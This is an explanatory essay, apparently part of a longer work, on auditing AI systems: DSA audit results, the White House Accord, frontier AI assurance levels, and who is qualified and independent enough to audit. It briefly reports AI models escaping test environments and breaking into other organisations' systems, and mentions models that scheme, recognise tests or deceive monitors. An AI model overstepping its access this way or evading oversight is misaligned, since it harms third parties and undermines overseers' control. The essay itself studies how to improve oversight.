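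The city could argue that it has a duty to pay welfare only to people entitled to it, and that its caseworkers were already choosing whom to investigate, with biases nobody had measured as closely. If a model had allowed the city to investigate fewer honest people, some applicants would have been better off. Porter and colleagues' test is whether affected people could *reasonably* reject the system. The council's opposition does not settle that question alone, but it is strong evidence that the city had not yet justified the system to those who bore most of the risk.

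Extra safeguards might not have persuaded benefit recipients to accept AI in welfare decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which offering recipients a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of such systems. An appeal helps people whom a model has wrongly flagged, but many recipients apparently did not want a model used to assess them at all.

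### Judging the purpose before the performance

On one view, an assessor should have addressed the council's objection before anyone ran a bias test, because a system with an unethical purpose fails however well it performs. Suppose an employer wants to reject applicants who are likely to join a trade union, and asks the hiring vendor for a tool to identify them. The vendor delivers one that is right 98% of the time, with equal error rates for men and women. These good scores do not count in the tool's favour. A less accurate version would do less harm, so an assessor would be wrong to average the tool's scores for accuracy, fairness and purpose.

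Methods for building ethical assurance cases follow this order. In Burr and Leslie's method, developers examine the goal at the planning stage, and the right decision may be not to proceed with the project. Porter and colleagues assess whether the *use* of a system is acceptable, so a well-engineered system can still fail the assessment if its use is not. An ordinary performance test begins after someone has decided what the system is for, and it doesn't assess whether that purpose is acceptable.

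Legislators can turn some judgments about purpose into norms. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidance applies the ban to recruitment. An assessor who finds that a hiring tool scores applicants' emotions in video interviews doesn't need to measure how accurately it does so. The assessor relies on a moral judgment that legislators have made and can be held to account for.

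No law had settled whether Amsterdam should use a model, Smart Check, to screen welfare applicants. An assessor who declared this purpose acceptable or unethical would have been taking a side in a political dispute. But leaving the purpose out of the report would have given readers the impression that approval depended only on the bias figures. It would have been more accurate to put the council's objection on the first page, explain that the tests did not address it, and say which elected official had decided to go ahead and why.

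## What an AI audit should examine

Amsterdam's bias tests did not address the Participation Council's objection because nobody had asked the testers to do so. Every assessment has a limited scope, and people who agree that AI needs auditing disagree about what that scope should be. The White House and some audit firms, such as LBMC and Linford & Co, favour examining the organisation's controls. Most firms that test AI examine the model or the product built on it. Critics of both approaches want to know how a system affects people, and some researchers would start with the developer's own safety claims and check whether they are true. An assessor could do all of this for one company, but it would cost a great deal, so laws and contracts usually require less.

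### Controls

President Trump and executives of six AI companies chose controls when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
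2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

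*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who started immediately might therefore have no minimum standards to test against for the first month. If each company writes its own standards, the auditor will have to judge whether they are suitable criteria. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

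One good reason to examine controls is that they outlast models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards and developers keep replacing it (about every 110 days for major releases, by a 2024 estimate). The rules on who may approve a release change much less often. Testing a model also can't show whether a thief could copy its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it without safeguards, so auditors need to examine the company's security too.

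But a control can work every day and still measure the wrong thing, as the hiring vendor's bias test did when an employer raised the cut-off score. The risk is greater under the Accord because nobody has settled what a working control on a model's intentions looks like. An auditor could reduce this risk by testing the monitoring directly. For example, engineers could train a model to do something forbidden and run it without warning the monitoring staff, much as an assessor plants errors in a recruiter's queue. The auditor would need to know a lot about models, and the work would already be starting to go beyond an examination of controls.

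The EU's AI Act also starts with the organisation. It legally requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. The assessment covers the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, including test results. A vendor of hiring systems picks the tests and does the assessment itself, without needing an outside assessor. The Accord provides for an outside assessor but has no legal force.

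An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws.

### The model or the product

Outsiders who work with the leading AI companies have mostly tested models. Gomez and colleagues list three examples: METR tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill at cyberattacks. The researchers found little evidence that outside assurance covered how the companies govern themselves. AIUC-1 similarly focuses on products, and New York's Local Law 144 on a single statistic about a hiring tool's results.

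A test of the model examines the source of the risk. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it matters less whether a manager approved its release. Buyers can also compare two products on the same test, but they can't compare controls that way when each company designs its own.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because tests show it lacks a dangerous ability, but this argument gets weaker as models get better. Once a model has the ability, safety depends on the filters, access rules and monitoring around it, and Gomez and colleagues note that filters miss some harmful requests. An assessor then has to examine the whole product in use.

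### Effects on people

Applicants care whether they get a fair chance at the job, and neither a clean report on controls nor a low error rate can establish that. Someone assessing the tool's effects would ask who got interviews, who complained, and what happened to the people it rejected.

Working out what caused the effects is difficult. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 older applicants got interviews the year before an employer adopted the tool, and only 70 the year after. The tool may have caused the drop, or the employer may have been filling different jobs. To separate the two explanations, the employer could send a random half of its vacancies through the tool and have recruiters screen the rest. If, over enough vacancies, 7% of older applicants got interviews with the tool and 10% without it, the tool would be the likely cause. An experiment like this takes months and needs the employer's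 cooperation. It is much harder to run on a social network that nearly everyone already uses.

Auditing an AI system's effects works well when harms are frequent and people can correct them, but poorly when a single failure could be catastrophic. An auditor can count wrongly rejected job applicants, and the employer can then invite them to interview, but it would be reckless to wait for a biological attack to find out whether a safeguard worked.

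The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an audit of effects. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers how auditors could examine such risks by sampling a platform's content and checking whether it is legal, but audit firms have mostly focused on documentation.

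### What the Digital Services Act audits concluded

The Digital Services Act requires an independent audit every year for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains that after a negative opinion, the auditor must also recommend how to comply and by when.

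KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from 2025. Nineteen gave a negative overall opinion, one was positive, one was positive with comments, and the reports on Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. However, 79% of the opinions on individual obligations were positive, 15% were positive with comments, and only 6% were negative. A platform can meet nearly all of its obligations and still get a negative overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how people see the audits, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

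Auditors found the most failures where the law was specific. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content, without undue delay, what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. This duty matters to users, and an auditor can check it by sampling notices. In 43% of the reports, the auditor gave a negative opinion on it. Auditors did not always rely on controls. KPMG found that controls at the fashion retailer Zalando often existed but were never strong enough to support an opinion, so it tested the results directly, either alone or together with the controls.

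The auditors were much more cautious about systemic risks. Albert (2025) reviewed the nineteen reports from the first round in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors had largely confined themselves to procedure. They checked whether a platform had documented a risk assessment process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. The Act also requires a fresh risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to carry one out. They had no benchmark for what counts as critical, which they would have needed to say that a particular launch had required an assessment.

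Some benchmarks in the first DSA audits came from the platforms themselves, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) found significant challenges even in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency, which is simpler to assess than their effect on public debate. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four audit reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, argues for also testing how the algorithms behave towards users.

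In the first round, auditors declined to give an opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Commission was investigating all four, and an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to hold back in such cases because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. The Act requires auditors who can't reach an opinion to explain why, but Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that it allows them to decline to give one because of a Commission investigation.

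The concern about unseen evidence is legitimate, but every auditor faces some version of it, and the firms have handled it inconsistently. In 2025, X's auditor issued a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, even though it gave no negative opinion on any single obligation. KPMG reports that the same circumstance led the auditor of Facebook and Instagram to issue no overall opinion. A reader comparing the results would think X had done worse, but the difference may lie in how the two firms treated the same problem.

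X's first-round auditor, FTI Consulting, gave an opinion despite the Commission's investigation and was the only firm to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. Among other gaps, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm contributed to the risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission might reach a different view, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation. Albert takes this as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

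The Act lets platforms change auditors, and nobody outside X can be sure why it replaced FTI. FTI's report also left unclear what standard its reasonable assurance rested on. KPMG, a competitor, observed that it was one of only two first-round reports that did not use ISAE 3000. Still, a platform that can replace its auditor after a bad report can influence the next report, even when the law sets the list of obligations.

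### Developers' claims and frontier AI auditing

Another approach is to check a developer's claims about its own system, such as claims about a control, a test result or an effect on users. This gives the assessor something definite to check, and a false claim is embarrassing even if people disagree about the standard behind it. However, as in any attestation engagement, the developer chooses what to claim and can make the audit easier by claiming less.

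*Frontier AI Auditing* deals with this by adding a second task. Under its definition, outside experts use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' safety and security claims and also to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The standards include laws and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. The definition covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, breaches of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The paper leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

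It also recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole. An auditor who examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole company commits what the paper calls an *abstraction error*. For instance, the auditor might test a well-behaved public chatbot while the company's engineers use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. The company might loosen a filter the week after the test. Components that are safe alone might do harm when an agent combines them. The public service might be secure while the servers that store the model are easy to break into.

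For the same reason, the paper would have audits cover models that a company uses only internally. Events since January have strengthened its case. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino. An auditor who examined only released products would have had no reason to look at how the companies isolated their tests.

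The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much an auditor would need to see:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
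| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the system's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
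| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January it considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. It expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest.

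According to the paper, one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Reviewing a developer's own assessment is closer to verifying a claim than to examining a whole company. The auditors that the six signatories of the Accord have promised to hire could do much more than that, or much less. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. One company might settle for a few weeks of queries, while another gives its auditor free access to the company.

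The scale has a flaw, because a higher level means both that the auditor is more confident and that the conclusion covers more of the company, and these can vary separately. An auditor might be almost certain about one narrow property of one model, or have a weak but useful impression of the whole company, and readers can't tell these apart from a single number. ISAE 3000 has the assessor state the subject matter and the level of assurance separately.

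A conclusion about the whole company also needs criteria for the whole company. An auditor can check whether staff followed the release procedure, but "overall risk" is almost as hard to measure as "fairness". The paper acknowledges that researchers still have to develop a standard way of combining the separate findings. Until they do, two auditors with full access could see the same facts and disagree about whether the company is safe enough. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing. Their warning about partial audits is still sound, and an auditor can act on it without reaching a conclusion about the whole company by listing the models, systems and sites that the work did not cover.

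### How much access an auditor needs

An outsider who can only use a company's public products can't tell which models the company runs internally or whether it left bad results out of its published tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore asks for deep access, which might include reading sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Unlike an audit that needs deep access, testing from outside is something the company can't refuse or narrow. ProPublica did not need Northpointe's approval to compare COMPAS scores with arrest records. In hiring, a tester could send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and count the invitations to interview. The employers wouldn't know which applications were tests. If the older applicants received fewer invitations, though, the tester would need inside access to find out whether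 the software or the recruiters were responsible.

Some accountants think auditors currently get too little access to give any opinion. Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* argues that AI companies withhold the essential records: the model's weights, the origin of its training data, the company's threshold for restricting sensitive outputs, and the *reward model*, which scores a model's outputs during training so that it learns to produce the kind its developer prefers. The article concludes that without these records, an honest auditor would have to issue a disclaimer instead of an opinion.

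Whether this is right depends on the claim. If the vendor says its tool invented qualifications in fewer than 1% of its March summaries, the underlying records are the applications and the summaries. An assessor who has both can test the claim, and would learn little more from the model's billions of weights because nobody can read them like a ledger. If the vendor says it never trained the tool on applicants' medical records, the summaries can't settle the matter, and an assessor who can't see the training data should disclaim, as the article recommends.

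The article proposes that auditors examine training objectives and reward models much as they examine a bank's controls. This could help explain why a model behaves as it does and might reveal a goal the company would prefer not to discuss. But an employer would still need someone to test the tool itself.

Gomez and colleagues note that the technical information that makes an audit better also increases the security risk, since each person with access to a model's weights gives a thief another way to get them. An auditor should therefore work out what evidence each claim requires and ask only for that. If the company refuses, the report should name the claim that the auditor couldn't check.

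### Scope set by the client

When no law fixes the scope of an audit, the company paying for it usually has the most say. Desai, chief executive of Schellman, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Schellman sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but a well-known case in hiring unfolded almost exactly as Desai describes.

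HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, including through recorded video interviews. Critics had attacked the company for analysing applicants' faces. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. The announcement presented HireVue as a leader in ethical AI for hiring and quoted the audit's finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

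The audit covered much less than that sentence suggests. ORCAA examined one use of the product, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, so the audit did not support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the report, objected in *Fast Company* that it did not examine facial analysis or the prediction of employees' performance, the features that had attracted the criticism. Even for the assessment ORCAA examined, "as advertised" meant as measured against HireVue's own claims.

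A narrow scope can be reasonable. An audit of every HireVue assessment for every kind of job would have taken far longer, and a company may sensibly begin with a product that many customers use. A narrow scope becomes a problem when it leaves out what people were worried about and the publicity doesn't mention the omission. An employer in 2021 would have learned nothing about facial analysis from ORCAA's finding, even if that was the employer's concern.

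A regulator can prevent some of this by setting the audit's scope, as the Digital Services Act does with its list of obligations. Where no regulator does, the contract can give the auditor more freedom. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. A client who resists an open-ended bill could agree in advance on a sum for unplanned work and let the auditor decide how to spend it.

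### The expectation gap

The *expectation gap* is accountants' term for the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what the auditor did. In financial auditing, a clean opinion means only that the auditor believes the accounts are fairly stated in all material respects. Many people take it to mean that the company is healthy or that nobody there has committed fraud, but a company can publish accurate accounts that show it is about to fail.

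AI audits are prone to a wider gap between what the auditor examined and what readers assume, because readers have less experience of them and people often describe AI in grand terms. An employer who reads that someone has audited a hiring tool for bias may assume that the auditor checked for bias by age and disability. An applicant may assume that the auditor approved of using the tool at all. Both assumptions are understandable, since someone who has not read the report has only the word "audited" to go on, and the vendor has little reason to correct a mistake that makes its product look better.

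The gap can also make a company look worse than it is. Someone who reads only the overall opinions on the large platforms in 2025 could conclude that most of them ignore the law. Most auditors' 2025 reports included a table with a result for each obligation, which KPMG notes was not the case the year before. A reader can use such a table to see which obligation a platform failed and decide whether it matters to them.

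Better wording can close only part of the gap between what the public expects of an audit and what it delivers. Sometimes the public reasonably expects something the auditor could have done, such as testing the feature people were arguing about. A clearer statement of the scope would only make that omission easier to see, so the audit should be wider. In other cases people expect a guarantee that no auditor could give, and the report should explain why.

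For the hiring tool, the first page might state that the assessor compared the selection rates of men and women in version 4.2 between January and March, but did not examine age, disability, the accuracy of the rankings or how recruiters used them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings also carry conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, for example when the vendor releases version 4.3. Because the vendor will still prefer to quote the favourable result without the exclusions, the assessor's contract can require any advertisement that mentions the result to include them, and allow the assessor to withdraw the report if the vendor leaves them out.

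## Who is qualified to answer each question

A report on the hiring tool can state its scope clearly and still be wrong, because the person who signed it misread the evidence or wanted to keep the vendor's business. Most readers can't repeat the work, so they have to decide whether to trust the assessor. An assessor needs three things:

- *Competence in the subject*: enough knowledge of the field, whether language models, recruitment or ethics, to recognise a mistake in it.
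- *Competence in evidence*: the skill to draw a sample, find out whether a record is complete and word a conclusion no more strongly than the evidence allows.
- *Independence*: freedom from interests or relationships that could bend the conclusion.

Few people combine independence, knowledge of the subject, and skill in testing. The engineer who built the tool knows it better than anyone but can't assess it independently. A retired recruiter with no ties to the vendor may spot an invented qualification but not know whether 50 summaries are enough to test. An accountant may sample bias-test records correctly without noticing that the test compares the wrong scores.

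Each question also requires different knowledge. An assessor who examines the vendor's sign-off rule has to understand how a software company releases a new version. One who measures invented qualifications has to understand language models and job applications. Nobody has settled what an assessor would have to know to declare the bookkeeper's ranking morally right.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

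The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire an external auditor or evaluator. Desai argued in November 2026 that the Accord never defines who qualifies for this work, what independence requires or how an assessor should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls. If that firm found a serious security flaw, it would have to criticise its own design and risk losing a client. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the quality of their work.

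Desai's firm, Schellman, sells this kind of work, as the article discloses. But Desai writes that experience in assurance doesn't automatically qualify anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system, a caveat that applies to Schellman too.

The timetable that followed in December did not include a definition. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is normally one of a company's own controls. If an auditor monitored a model every day and reported when it misbehaved, someone else would have to assess whether that monitoring worked.

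AI companies may write the missing rules on assessors' qualifications themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and needs a federal regulator's approval for its rules. Without a similar check, AI developers would decide who is qualified to examine them.

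### Accountants

Accountants can credibly claim to be good at assessing evidence. *A new frontier*, written by an AICPA staff member for the Journal of Accountancy, bases the case for accountants on their professional standards, licensing and independence. In it, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA says that engagements on many subjects share a rigorous assurance process. This argument is persuasive for the vendor's approvals, where the work is checking a list for completeness and tracing a sample.

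The case for relying on accountants is less persuasive for the tool's outputs. The article says licensing rules require accountants to have the necessary expertise on their teams, including an understanding of computer code and of how to test a system, but a requirement doesn't ensure that experts are available. According to Accounting Today, the joint paper from the AICPA and CPA Canada accepts that a team led by an accountant may need to bring in data scientists or AI engineers. An accountant's training also doesn't settle whether an employer may count time out of work spent caring for others against applicants.

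The profession also has money at stake. Kissin (2025), in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services, hoping to repeat their success in selling assurance on companies' environmental and social records. CPA Canada calls accountants "uniquely positioned" to help close the trust gap, but a professional body would be expected to say this about its members.

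Accountants' independence rules are stricter than most, but the client still pays the accountant. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before the work starts, in which the vendor considers its own risks and so helps set the criteria. An accountant who gives in to the vendor at that stage can follow every later rule and still produce a report that leaves out the tool's main weakness.

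### Certification firms

Certification firms work under rules about both competence and independence. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard, forbids them from consulting on management systems. A firm that has done a client's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires knowledge of AI and its risks from the audit team and from the people who decide whether to issue the certificate. The team can include a technical expert, who must work alongside an auditor and can't act as one.

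Some audit firms gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 before the text of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for those firms, was final. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the American accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025.

Even a team that meets the new rules has shown only that it can examine a management system. It can check whether the vendor tracks the risk of biased rankings but may not know how to measure the bias.

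### Technical evaluators

Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know how models behave, including how a model might recognise a test, but their methods are less settled than an accountant's. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes systems evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard of Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI for clients, says that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's responses vary. An evaluator who runs each case only once can't tell whether the model answers it reliably.

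Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is hard to reconcile with these criteria. Evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

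Even if Anthropic paid Accenture a full billion dollars, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, so Accenture could afford to lose the client. The loss might matter much more to the specialist unit that does the evaluating. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the models.

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but its critics point to personal ties. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replies that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable answer about that investigation, but it doesn't address future ones. Accounting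 rules bar anyone whose spouse is a director of an audit client from joining the audit team. A similar rule would be harder for METR to follow than for accounting firms, because the research community is small and many of the people who understand these models have worked for a developer or know someone who does.

An evaluator also depends on the developer for access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have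 read it differently.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Even good evaluators can't make up for evidence they don't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

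### Government institutes

A government institute can do the same technical work without funding from the developer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, most of them American. Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under a public body's oversight.

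Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need inside access to a model. Under public oversight, private firms could do tests that need only ordinary access and most governance and security audits. The study shows who audits what, but the researchers did not measure which arrangements catch the most problems. In their recommendations, they assume that existing arrangements suit the industries that use them.

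The plan would also require many people, possibly hundreds in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. An institute independent of developers still answers to a government, which may want its own country's developers to stay ahead.

### Internal auditors

An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board. Gomez and colleagues argue that this position gives internal auditors deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders get. Under the hiring vendor's sign-off rule, an internal auditor could notice an untested release within days, while an outside auditor might not find it until the following year.

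Internal auditors find it harder to stay independent, particularly in a fast-moving company still run by its founders. Expertise is also scarce. An internal auditor with ordinary training can examine who may approve a release but needs AI specialists to examine the model. One option Gomez and colleagues consider is for an in-house chief audit executive to bring in outside specialists. This could give the board better information, but an employer buying the tool should still treat the result as the vendor's own account.

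### Ethicists, applicants, regulators and courts

An ethicist can find the weak step in an argument and may notice something that engineers and auditors have overlooked, such as who usually gives up work to care for a parent. An ethicist can sign a reasoned opinion under their own name, but another competent ethicist could sign the opposite one. If the vendor pays for the opinion, readers are less likely to detect bias in it than in a count of invented qualifications.

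Applicants know things that the employer's records leave out, such as why someone stopped work. They aren't independent and shouldn't have to be, because their role is to describe how the tool affects them. Deciding who speaks for them is harder. A carers' group may represent the bookkeeper well but have little to say about an applicant who has been in prison.

Regulators have legal authority but may lack expertise, as the commissioner responsible for enforcing New York's hiring law told the city council. Courts are independent of the vendor and can order it to hand over records that an assessor might never see. But judges act only when someone sues, usually after the harm is done, and they decide whether the employer broke the law, though a lawful ranking may still be wrong.

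### AIUC's several roles

AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents, is a useful case for considering what independence requires because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, one organisation writes the standard, another accredits the certification firms, and those firms issue the certificates.

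A critic could say that AIUC gains at every step from certifying more agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest throughout and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Outside auditors are only a partial safeguard, because they need AIUC's accreditation and the vendor chooses which of them to hire. Sensiba announced a provisional accreditation while it was still undergoing its witness audit, the trial audit that leads to full accreditation.

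AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. Insurers have supported good testing before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote electrical safety standards and tested products against them.

The reply depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. Suppose it earns $60,000 a year from a vendor whose agent has a 2% chance of causing an insured loss of $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so if AIUC bore all of it, it would do better to refuse the certificate. If another insurer bore 80% of the loss and AIUC still earned $60,000, AIUC's expected loss would be only $20,000, and it would profit from certifying the agent.

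Insurance also gives AIUC more reason to worry about a leak of confidential records than about wrongly rejected applicants, because the customer will probably file a claim over a leak, while the applicants may never sue.

Both readings are plausible. AIUC could help outsiders choose between them by publishing how many agents fail certification, how much of the insured risk it keeps and how often certified agents lead to claims. Having another organisation accredit the auditors would remove one of the conflicts. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, and Desai praises the joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA in the same article that calls for stronger independence.

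### When the lead auditor can't judge the specialist

Few people have every kind of competence, so a team usually does the assessment. ISAE 3000 lets an assessor use a specialist's work, but the assessor must evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, understand the field well enough to agree on the task, and evaluate whether the result is adequate. The person leading the engagement must also know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. The report may mention the specialist, but it must not imply that the specialist's involvement reduces the lead's responsibility.

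Suppose an accountant leads the examination of the hiring tool, and a data scientist reports finding no invented qualifications in 299 summaries. The accountant can check that the summaries came from a random sample and that nobody removed awkward cases. But if the data scientist used a language model to find the errors, the accountant may not know that language models can miss half of them. Readers would then trust the result more because the accountant signed it, even though the signature added little to the data scientist's work.

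A lead can test some specialists without mastering their field, for example by planting false qualifications in the summaries and counting how many the data scientist's method finds. A second specialist could also repeat the analysis without seeing the first result. Neither check helps much if nobody knows the right answer, as when a specialist concludes that a frontier model is not hiding a dangerous ability.

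In that case, the lead should leave the claim out of the conclusion and say so, or let the specialist report separately. Similarly, international ethics rules that take effect in mid-December 2026 bar accountants from using an outside expert's work if they can't determine whether the expert is competent and objective.

An American federal judge who is not a scientist faces a similar problem when deciding whether an expert's testimony rests on reliable methods. But the opposing party can help the judge by cross-examining that witness and calling its own expert. An assurance engagement has no opposing party to do this unless someone pays for one.

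A technical evaluator who leads the team needs an auditor as much as an accountant in that role needs a data scientist. The evaluator may run excellent tests but accept the vendor's change log without asking whether it is complete.

### Building a profession

A recognised qualification would make it easier for a lead auditor to judge specialists. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) cites a British government estimate that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, 84 of them specialists, with revenues of just over £1 billion. Kissin adds that AI developers themselves provide most of these goods and services, and that some of what they sell as "assurance" is light-touch advice. A buyer would struggle to tell which of the 524 firms could test a hiring tool.

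In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the government favoured starting with the certification or registration of individual professionals, because the standards needed to accredit firms were still immature. It planned to bring professional and standards bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and it announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These bodies can set rules on conflicts of interest in the code straight away, but for the skills framework they have to answer a question that Tim Gordon of the consultancy Best Practice AI put to ICAEW: "what are we even measuring people against?"

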